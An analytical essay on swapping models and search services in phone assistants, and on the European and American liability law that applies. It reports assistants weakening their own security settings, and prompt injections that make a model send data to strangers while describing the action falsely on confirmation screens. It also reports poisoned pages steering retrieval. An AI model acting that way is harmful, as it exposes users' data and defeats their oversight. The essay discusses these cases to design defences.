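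If a model misbehaves at rate *p* and a safeguard stops a share *s* of its harmful acts, 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *s*) harmful acts get through in 1,000 tasks. Adding the safeguard to the riskier model prevents more harm than switching to the safer model when *s* is greater than 1 minus the safer model's rate divided by the riskier one's. Here that threshold is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. If the riskier model misbehaved in only 4% of tasks, the threshold would be 75%. But to offset the gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's test, a safeguard would have to stop almost 99% of harmful acts. This is a good argument for letting users choose among reasonably safe models and keeping out the worst.

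The confirmation also makes a bad choice less harmful. With it, a user who picks the riskier model suffers 14 more harmful acts than she would with the safer one, rather than 70 more.

All of this assumes that the confirmation works equally well whatever has gone wrong, which may not be true, especially if the model writes the text on the confirmation screen. A prompt injection that makes the model send the booking details to a stranger could also make it describe the action as a message to the user's sister. If half of all harmful acts came with a false description and the user approved all of those, the riskier model would cause 48 harmful acts instead of 16, and the safer one 6 instead of 2. The operating system can avoid this by showing the actual recipient and message, but it can't do much about users who get so many requests that they approve them without reading.

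Using a second model to check the first has a similar problem. Suppose a checker that fails 8% of the time reviews the safer model's 10 mistakes. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the checker would let through fewer than one harmful act on average. But when Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the other models, the attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time. If all 10 mistakes came from attacks like these, and the attacks worked as often on the checker, it would miss between 4 and 8 of them.

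If everyone uses the same model, an attacker who finds a way to hijack it can hijack everyone's assistant at once. Having a mix of models in use gives better protection against simple attacks: none of the simple attacks that had worked on the weak Qwen3 VL model worked on Opus 4.5. A mix protects much less against the best attacks, since one family of very similar attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

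### Limits that hold whichever model runs

An operating system can limit the damage by keeping private data away from the model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) modified Android to do this in *AOHP*. Their system replaces sensitive values, such as a card number or home address, with placeholders before the model reads them, and keeps the real values in a protected store called a vault.

In the flight example, the model would presumably see the arrival time but only placeholders for the booking reference and the sister's phone number. The model writes the text message and asks the system to send it to the placeholder for her number. A trusted program checks whether the rules allow this, asks the user if necessary, and fills in the real number, which the model never sees.

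Suppose the email also tells the model to send the booking reference to a stranger. The model has only the placeholder, so it can't disclose the reference by itself. The system also labels each private value and keeps the label when the model copies the value or combines it with other text. Before labelled data leaves the phone, the system checks where it came from and where it is going, and can block the transfer or ask the user. Purchases always need her explicit approval. None of these checks requires the model to recognise the attack.

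Recognising an attack often isn't enough to prevent it. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, MiniMax M3 identified a risk in 98% of its runs in OpenClaw, but the attacks succeeded in 31%. In all three assistants, the most successful attacks were on the setup, where the assistant weakened its own security settings while doing a job the user had asked for. An operating system should therefore not let an assistant change its own limits.

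Zhao and colleagues tested their system with OpenClaw on 30 tasks in real apps. The assistant completed 76% of the work, compared with 54% on ordinary Android, and used about half as much text. Stronger protection therefore doesn't have to make an assistant less useful, although much of the gain probably came from simpler ways to operate apps. The evidence on security is weaker because they examined individual cases and did not measure how many attacks the system stops. The system also has to infer what is sensitive when app developers don't mark private fields.

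Less ambitious versions already exist. *ClawSafety* (2026) includes NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw, which limits the internet addresses the assistant can contact and the files it can open. These limits also apply whichever model the user connects.

Limits of this kind would make it much easier to offer a choice. Ten models in ten assistants make 100 combinations, and each new model adds ten more, so nobody could test every combination thoroughly. A platform owner can test the limits once per operating system version, then use shorter tests to exclude the worst combinations. This design supports Apple's aim of having the operating system in charge, but it protects users of a rival's model as well as users of Siri.

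The operating system can't judge whether the content of a message is true. If the new model confuses departure with arrival, the message still goes to the right person with the user's approval and breaks no rule. For mistakes like that, users still depend on the quality of the model they chose.

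## Swapping the search service behind the answers

Assistants usually search the web before they answer questions about news, prices or timetables, so even a good model gives a wrong answer if the search service returns the wrong page.

### How an assistant looks something up

Suppose the user in the flight example asks which terminal her sister should drive to. The answer depends on current information, so the model writes a short search query, such as the flight number and "arrival terminal". For a harder question, it may write several queries, read the results and then write more.

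The retrieval backend searches its index, a record of pages that its crawler (a program that follows links across the web) has collected. Some backends match words, while others convert the query and the pages into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. The backend then ranks the matches using signs of quality such as links from other sites, the page's age and earlier users' clicks.

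The orchestrator opens the first few results, cuts them into passages and gives the most relevant ones to the model. The model writes its answer from these passages and usually adds citations. Pages that the backend missed or ranked too low never reach the model.

Now suppose the airline moved from Terminal 1 to Terminal 3 last week, and the same model uses two different indexes:

| | Index A | Index B |
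|---|---|---|
| Last visit to the airport's page | Yesterday | Six weeks ago |
| First result | The airport's page, with Terminal 3 | A travel blog about parking at Terminal 1 |
| Second result | The airline's notice of the move | The airport's old page, with Terminal 1 |
| The assistant's answer | Terminal 3 | Terminal 1 |

The model reports its sources correctly both times, and with Index B it has two sources that agree. A more careful model might detect that the pages are old and search again, but it can't find a notice that isn't in the index.

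A simple formula shows why a better model makes up for so little of this. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the backend finds a page with the right answer. The model is right with probability *a* when it has such a page and *b* when it doesn't, so

accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time when the search backend finds the right page (*a*) and 20% of the time when it doesn't (*b*). With a backend that finds the right page 90% of the time, 87.5% of answers are correct. With one that finds it 60% of the time, 65% are correct. If the user keeps the weaker backend but switches to a model that raises *a* to 99%, accuracy rises only to about 67%.

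Real differences can be large too. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 830 research questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The model answered 55.9% correctly with a standard word-matching search method and 70.1% with one based on embeddings, which also required fewer searches. Both methods searched the same documents, whereas two companies' indexes also differ in what they contain. The questions were deliberately hard to research, so the gap is probably smaller for everyday ones.

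### False and planted pages

Someone who wants to mislead assistants doesn't have to hijack them. A false page that the backend ranks highly may be enough.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI companies, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims that are circulating in the news. In August 2025, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, largely because more of them could now search the web. The share of answers that rejected the false claim rose from 51% to 65%. Web search therefore seems to have made the chatbots more likely both to reject false claims and to repeat them, though their models also changed during that year.

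*PoisonedRAG* (2024) isolates the effect of retrieval better. Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, and the models then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Attacks should succeed much less often on the open web, where an attacker also has to outrank established sites and get past spam filters. The success rate there depends on the search company, which is a good reason to test a backend before letting users switch to it.

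Giving a model documents can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs Are Not Safer*, asked 11 models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave more unsafe answers when they had the passages. Meta's Llama 3 8B went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. The passages were often harmless, so filtering out dangerous pages wouldn't fully solve the problem. Newer models may behave differently, but a company that tests a model's refusals without search still learns little about the assistant that people will use.

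Citations are supposed to let users catch such errors. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 requests at least partly wrong, although a Google search for each excerpt found the original among the first three results. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

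A larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, also from 2025, used ordinary questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four assistants and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. Each product combined its own model with its own search, so neither study can show which of the two caused a mistake, and a user who gets a wrong citation can't tell either.

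### Why there are so few indexes

Outside Russia and China, only Google and Microsoft run very large general indexes of the web. Brave and the British company Mojeek have smaller ones, and many other search engines buy most of their results. In August 2025, Microsoft stopped selling raw Bing results to most outside developers and directed them to a service for AI agents in its own cloud. The ten search services on an assistant's menu might therefore draw on only three or four indexes.

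Money is one obstacle. A company has to crawl and store billions of pages before it can offer a decent product, and investors treated search as a "no fly zone", according to the court findings that the U.S. Department of Justice cites in its appeal brief. Some websites also block smaller companies' crawlers but allow Google's, which brings them visitors.

The other obstacle is user data. The brief quotes Google's chief scientist: "We don't have better algorithms than anyone else. We just have more data." Microsoft gets many more searches on Windows computers because Bing is the default in Edge, and Bing's results there became nearly as good as Google's. Small companies may gain the most from extra data, since the court found that even a little can noticeably improve a search engine that has hardly any.

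Assistants could make new search indexes more viable. Companies that make assistants need search results and can pay for them, so an index no longer has to attract its own users to earn money. But it still has to be good enough to sell, and American and European authorities are trying to help new indexes reach that standard sooner.

### What American rivals can get from Google

After finding that Google had illegally monopolised search, Judge Mehta ordered it to help its competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) reserves this help for "Qualified Competitors", which can be search engines or companies whose AI products answer questions on a wide range of topics. They must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security, and plan to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search advertising.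 They must qualify again every year. The government decides who qualifies, with advice from a five-member Technical Committee.

The words "or with" should let OpenAI qualify without building a conventional search engine. Google (2025) complained that the government's proposed definitions would let in far more companies than the government had previously sought. But a small assistant company that wants to buy good results without competing in search would probably not qualify.

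A Qualified Competitor gets a single snapshot of Google's index. For each page, it lists the web address, the dates when Google first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score, a device label and any duplicates. It leaves out Google's ranking signals, and the competitor has to collect the pages itself. In the terminal example, Index B's owner could learn from the snapshot that the airport's page exists, but not that the airline has moved. The snapshot starts to go out of date immediately, so it is much more useful for building an index than for keeping one current.

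Google must also share, at least twice, the user data behind two of its ranking systems, which use what people searched for and how they responded to the results. Competitors pay the marginal cost of the snapshot and the user data. Google does not have to share its algorithms or, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's summary of the remedies, its advertising data.

The remedy most useful to an assistant is syndication, in which Google returns its ranked results for a competitor's queries in real time. Each licence lasts five years. In the first year, a competitor may send Google up to 40% of its annual American queries. The limit then falls each year, at a pace the court has yet to set, so that the competitor has to build its own index.

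A limit of 40% is more generous than it sounds, because competitors choose which queries to send. The failed search engine Neeva could answer 60% of queries from its own index, so under this order it could have sent Google the other 40% in the first year. After that, it would have had to improve quickly.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained the terms in an opinion published with the judgment. The judge chose five years because companies such as OpenAI testified that this would be long enough to become independent, and Brave had done so in about two. Google wanted to keep its usual control over how customers display its results, but the judge refused to let it require the "ten blue links" that an OpenAI executive had testified OpenAI didn't want to recreate. An assistant can therefore use the results in a spoken answer.

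A competitor can't use Google's results to train its model. The judge agreed with Google on this in a footnote, although the syndication terms don't mention training. A competitor also can't pass the results on to other companies. If Brave qualified, it couldn't resell Google's results to an assistant, but it could sell results from its own index, even if Google's data had helped improve that index. This is probably how the order would help small assistants that can't qualify.

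The judgment could cause trouble for assistants because it only requires Google to answer queries "from human end users" and excludes "synthetic queries" without defining them. If the exclusion covered every query a model writes to answer a user's question, such as one about a terminal, it would defeat the purpose of including AI companies. It's less clear whether it covers queries from an assistant that checks the user's flight every hour without being asked. FindLaw also notes that Google need not provide results from FastSearch, the faster and simpler search it built for its Gemini models, so competitors will get only Google's ordinary results.

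### What has taken effect during the appeal

The restrictions on Google's contracts have applied since 3 February 2026, but data sharing and search syndication take much longer to set up. In *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed in May, the U.S. Department of Justice expected competitors to get data and results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. The first three members of the Technical Committee had started full work only on 30 March. Once the government chooses privacy safeguards for the user data, Google has up to six months to put them in place.

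Google asked the judge to suspend these duties during its appeal. He refused in May but left Google free to ask again. His reasons were that sharing was still months away and nobody could yet show what harm it might do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). In mid-August, the two sides were still discussing legal protection for the committee's staff, according to a report filed by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The earliest dates therefore look optimistic, especially for user data.

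The application process has also caused a dispute. Companies have to describe their plans to qualify, and Google wanted access to the confidential information they give the committee. A DuckDuckGo executive warned that this would let Google read its competitors' business plans, Courthouse News reported. Some companies might not apply if their largest competitor could read the application.

### The European decision on search data

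On the day it adopted its decision on Android, the European Commission also specified how Google must share search data under Article 6(11) of the DMA. Google had already been offering data, but it removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, and hardly anyone took up the offer, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing. The new decision includes chatbots that offer search. It covers data from Google's free and paid results, with these limits:

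| What Google shares | What Google removes or makes less precise |
|---|---|
| The words of the query | Long queries and those with rare words |
| Language and type of device | Account details and search histories |
| Results that users saw, and their positions | Web addresses of paid results |
| How users interacted with the results | Exact times and durations |
| General location | Exact location |

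Recipients can use the data to correct spelling, rank pages, decide what to put in an index and improve the live search behind a chatbot's answers. They can't use it to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers or systematically copy Google's results. The data arrives at least seven days after the search, so it can show which kinds of pages people find useful but not that a terminal changed yesterday.

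A company qualifies if it has run a search engine in the EU for two years, or if it is younger but has raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT added web search in October 2024, so it should meet the two-year requirement when sharing begins in January 2027.

Google may charge the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its parent company's average cost of capital. In narrow circumstances it may add a further margin, but never when charging small and medium-sized companies. This should keep Google from setting a price that nobody can afford.

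Google can also assess whether sharing with a particular company "poses serious cyber security and data protection risks", according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), which covers both decisions. This lets Google judge its own competitors. An independent auditor must also check each recipient within six months and then every year, so Google isn't the only safeguard, which weakens the case for letting it turn companies away.

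Unlike the American order, the European decision doesn't make Google answer rivals' queries, so a company without an index still has to build one or buy results elsewhere. According to an analysis described by PPC Land, Bing and DuckDuckGo would benefit first because they can use the data immediately, while Ecosia and Qwant would have to build the capacity. If the EU's General Court grants Google's request to suspend the decision, all four will have to wait for the data.

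Both authorities try to give the makers of assistants better search services to choose from, but neither gives users a right to change the service inside Siri or Gemini. A user would benefit by picking an assistant that has a good search service or lets her choose one.

### The privacy cost

People search for things they wouldn't tell their friends. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches. It had replaced users' names with numbers but kept each person's searches together, and within days *The New York Times* had identified one woman from hers. The European data contains no search histories, which makes it much harder to identify people this way, but a single query can still include a name and an illness.

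Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that "Europeans' private searches would be exposed to unfamiliar companies" without their knowledge or consent, PPC Land reports. He also mentioned trade secrets and national security. In the American case, Google argued that disclosure could hurt advertisers and users' privacy, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. Google gains commercially from keeping the data, but the privacy risk is still real. Judge Mehta expects the American data to contain highly sensitive information even after safeguards, which is one reason he barred recipients from selling it without permission.

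Walker is right that nobody will ask the people whose searches Google shares. They bear the risk, while much of the benefit goes to people who use other services. The Commission's answer is to remove identifying details, ban recipients from passing the data on and review the method every two years. Whether this is enough depends on how hard it is to identify people from the final dataset, which independent experts should test before anyone receives the data.

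Privacy and usefulness conflict most over rare queries. If Google shared only queries that at least 30 people had typed, it would leave out most queries containing a private person's name, but also thousands of harmless ones about small towns and unusual products. Competitors already see plenty of searches for "weather" and need help mainly with the rare ones. The Commission's decision to remove long and unusual queries is sensible, but it makes the data less valuable to competitors.

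Competitors have a privacy argument too. DuckDuckGo attracts users by collecting less about them, and it told the American court that Google might refuse to syndicate results to a search engine with strong privacy protections by calling those protections out of the ordinary. The judge rejected Google's wording partly for this reason. Under his order, competitors decide how much to tell Google about a user, beyond what it needs to provide the service, detect abuse or obey the law. Google can use their queries only in the narrowest way its existing contracts allow. Without these rules, people who left Google for privacy might have their searches sent back to it.

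Syndication offers assistants the largest immediate gain in accuracy with the least loss of privacy, because Google doesn't share its own users' searches. But it also makes assistants dependent on Google. If they all used its results, a planted page that got past Google's ranking system could mislead every one of them, so the falling limit on queries makes sense.

Sharing user data is harder to justify until tests show that it can be done in a way that protects people's privacy and still improves a competitor's results. The index snapshot contains nobody's searches, so privacy is a poor reason to delay sharing it. The greater danger is a leak of the spam scores, which would show people who plant false pages what gets past Google's filters.

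## Who is liable for a harmful output under current law

Neither the EU nor the United States has a liability law written for assistants with replaceable parts. When a web page planted to mislead the assistant, a model error or a badly tested tool causes harm, courts have to apply general rules on defective products, negligence and defamation to decide which company owes compensation. The result can depend on whether the model came with the phone or the user added it.

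### Which losses European product law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 law. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

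Lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 law covered software. The new directive covers software whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, so an assistant and a model on OpenAI's servers both count as products. A large enough software update also counts as a new product, so if Apple rebuilt Siri in an update next year, the new rules could apply to Siri even on a phone bought in 2025.

But the directive covers only some kinds of loss. The table assumes that a defect caused each one:

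| What the assistant does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Sends the sister to the airport at the wrong hour, so she wastes time and parking fees | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Pays the wrong person | No, for the same reason |
| Forwards private emails to a stranger | No, though data protection law may allow a claim |
| Deletes the only copy of the family's videos | Yes |
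| Deletes a freelancer's work files | No, because she used the data professionally |
| Turns off the heating in winter, and the pipes burst | Yes |
| Sets a medicine reminder for the wrong dose, and the user falls ill | Yes |

Most everyday failures of an assistant probably resemble the first three. Someone who loses money that way has to rely on her contract or on her country's ordinary rules about fault.

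Wrong answers are a harder case than wrong actions because information is not a product under the directive. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. If an assistant states the wrong dose, its maker could argue that it, too, only supplied information. The counterargument is that the assistant's software produced the answer itself, whereas a person wrote the newspaper's advice. The recitals, which precede and explain the articles of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), support this view. They state that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The counterargument seems stronger, but courts will have to decide.

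### Whether a phone maker answers for a model the user chose

A phone maker is liable for a defective component that was built into the phone or connected to it "within the manufacturer's control", and so is the component's maker. The recitals list a voice-assistant service as a possible component. If the component was connected outside the phone maker's control, the injured person can claim for its defects only from the company that made it.

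A manufacturer has control if it integrates, connects or supplies the component itself, or if it "authorises or consents to" another company doing so. In an example from the recitals, a television maker presents its product as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The television maker is still liable for defects in the app. A manufacturer does not consent "merely by providing for the technical possibility of integration", by recommending certain brands or by failing to prohibit a component.

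These passages suggest the following answers for the iPhone, though no court has applied them to an assistant yet:

| How the model got there | Would Apple be liable for the model's defects? |
|---|---|
| Apple supplies it as part of Siri | Yes |
| Apple offers ChatGPT inside Siri, and the user turns it on | Probably, because Apple presents it as a feature of Siri |
| The user picks from a menu of models that Apple has approved | Probably, because Apple has authorised each one |
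| The user connects a model through an interface open to everyone | Probably not, because Apple has only made the connection possible |
| A developer uses a hidden interface, as pdfu did | Almost certainly not |
| The user installs a rival assistant as a separate app | Probably not, because the rival's maker supplies its own product |

The fourth row is the most open to dispute. The definition of control also mentions the ability to supply updates, and Apple can update every iPhone. A claimant could argue that this gives Apple control over whatever connects to the phone. However, Apple can't repair another company's model, and such a broad reading would leave the passage about technical possibility with almost no effect.

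EU law obliges Google to allow rival assistants on Android, so if Google certifies one, a court would have to decide whether the certificate amounts to consent.

This definition gives platform owners a reason not to vet models. Apple would take on more liability by testing ten models and approving the best than by letting users connect any model without checks. Another article of the directive weakens this incentive by requiring a court that is judging whether the phone itself is defective to consider the foreseeable effects of other products people will connect to it. If iOS let any model delete files without asking the user, the phone might be defective, no matter who made the model. Apple would therefore still have a reason to build limits that apply to every model.

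A user does not become a manufacturer by changing the model on her own phone. The directive treats someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer only if she does so outside the original maker's control and then supplies the product in the course of a commercial activity. A shop that sold phones with its own choice of model in place of Siri might qualify. Where no specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. Choosing a model from Apple's own menu would rarely meet that test, since Apple would have foreseen the change.

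The user's choice of model could still reduce her own compensation if she was negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning about it. If a defective assistant injures her sister, the choice would not reduce the sister's compensation, because the user is then a third party, and a third party's mistake doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability. The same rule applies to attackers, so a company whose assistant is defective because it obeys prompt injections can't pay less by blaming the person who planted one.

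### Proving the claim

Suppose an assistant deletes a family's videos, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether the orchestrator or the model was at fault. Once the user has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

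If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only needs to show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused the damage. They don't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Companies can disclose only the records they have. Apple's promise to keep no data on Private Cloud Compute protects the user's privacy, but it may leave no record of what the model did. A log on the user's phone, under the user's control, would preserve the evidence without giving Apple a copy.

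Free choice of model disadvantages the injured person most when she has to prove her claim. If Apple is liable for the model as a component, she can claim from Apple without finding out which part failed. If she connected the model herself, she may have to show whether the phone or the model was defective. She can sue both companies, but joint and several liability helps her only after she has proved that each is liable.

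There is another gap for assistants that people build themselves, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If someone installs OpenClaw and connects it to Claude, they might have a claim against Anthropic for a defect in the model, but probably none against the volunteers behind OpenClaw. A company that sells a product containing OpenClaw would also be liable for OpenClaw's defects.

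Manufacturers can escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. They will struggle to use this defence for prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years.

### How far the member states have got

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that Northern Ireland has to meet the same deadline, although it is outside the EU.

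If a country is late in passing the law a directive requires, its residents are worse off, because an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a company until that law is in place. Judges must still interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can. Two people in different countries with the same phone and the same injury could therefore have different rights for a while.

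Some national differences may last. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that may make it easier to qualify for relief from the burden of proof. The directive doesn't clearly permit that wording, so courts may have to decide whether it can stay.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties and fines but doesn't itself provide compensation. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits in enough detail for those companies to meet their own duties. This would help Apple if it put another company's model in Siri, but a user who connects a model herself has no right to the documentation.

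Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers how responsibility shifts along the supply chain, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on such a system, modifies it substantially or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out the high-risk use. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information they will provide.

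The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws regulate. An assistant that finds emails and sends texts is not normally high-risk, so Article 25 will matter mainly when somebody uses one for a task such as sorting applications.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. The directive would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault caused an AI system's output, including in claims for some losses that product law doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who lose money or suffer discrimination therefore depend on national fault rules, which vary by country.

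### American law and the claim against Google

American states set most of their own liability rules. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that a company owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her harm. In a design defect case, the court judges the product rather than the company's conduct. Depending on the state, it asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits compared with a reasonable alternative.

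The component-parts rule matters most for swapped models. The maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the part into a product and the integration makes the product defective.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously developed language models. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of her claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the judge decided only that Garcia had a plausible case.

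In considering the claim against Google, the judge distinguished between publishing an idea and supplying a part. If Character.AI had only used technology similar to what Google had made public, Google would not have been a component maker. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud computing service. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and that collaboration had not been enough to make the company responsible for how the seats worked in the car.

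The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted the app's maker. Routine services that anyone can buy don't count as substantial assistance, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to this customer. Google denied the allegations and said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai*.

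If other judges follow this reasoning, a supplier's risk of liability will grow with its involvement. Google's collaboration with Apple on Siri's models seems to count as participation in the design. OpenAI took no part when pdfu connected GPT-5.6 to Siri, so a victim suing OpenAI would have to prove that GPT-5.6 itself was defective.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this case and several similar ones, so the court will not decide whether Google was a component maker. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

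### Raine and the later cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility and has pointed out, among other things, that Adam broke its terms of use.

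MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI and paused them until they had a trial judge. The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Raine. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. The families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco on 1 December, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes one of them.

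Other courts have made only preliminary decisions. A federal judge ruled only that a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself could run alongside the state cases (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). In a stalking case, a San Francisco judge kept a user's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Model suppliers often hold the best evidence, such as these logs.

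The number of claims is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private claimants in one week of October. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported on a suit in which a pastor says that ChatGPT's answers led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. These are allegations so far.

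All of these cases against OpenAI involve the company's own chatbot, so none tests how a court would treat an assistant with parts from several companies.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This includes a user whose assistant injures another person. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or share the blame with others. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI systems products under federal law. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

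### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of someone else's information. It is the main reason Google isn't liable for a false page in its search results. It doesn't protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information.

A model draws on other people's text but writes new sentences. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* explains that developers can compare it to a search engine that summarises existing material, while critics call it an author. The critics are more persuasive when the model invents a fact, because no one else supplied it. When an assistant reads out a web page word for word, Section 230 should apply much as it does to search. A summary that adds a small error falls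 between these two cases.

Claimants can try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In November 2025, a California judge again refused to let Section 230 block claims that social media platforms harm young users, and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). But such claims can fail for other reasons. A New York judge dismissed claims about addictive gambling software because state law required a physical injury, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

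Replacing the model behind an assistant could change whether the assistant's maker is liable for an answer. If Siri displays an answer that ChatGPT wrote, Apple can argue that another company provided the information, and it might then have an immunity that it wouldn't have for Siri's own answer. This argument is much weaker when the assistant acts, because someone who sues over videos that Siri deleted isn't treating Apple as a publisher.

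Companies also invoke the First Amendment. In Garcia, the defendants argued that users have a right to receive a chatbot's speech. The judge was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The issue is also being argued in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, where a widow has told a federal court that free speech doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

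### False statements about people and companies

Defamation law covers harm to reputation, which product law mostly does not. In the best-known American case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and received a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI responded that the journalist knew the claim was false and that its terms warn users about errors, according to Ballard Spahr (2024). A Georgia court let the case proceed in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage.

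A warning on a chatbot's screen may not reach people who use the chatbot through an assistant. If Siri reads ChatGPT's answer aloud in its own voice, the listener may never see OpenAI's caution. A platform owner that lets users change models should therefore make sure they still get the warnings after the change.

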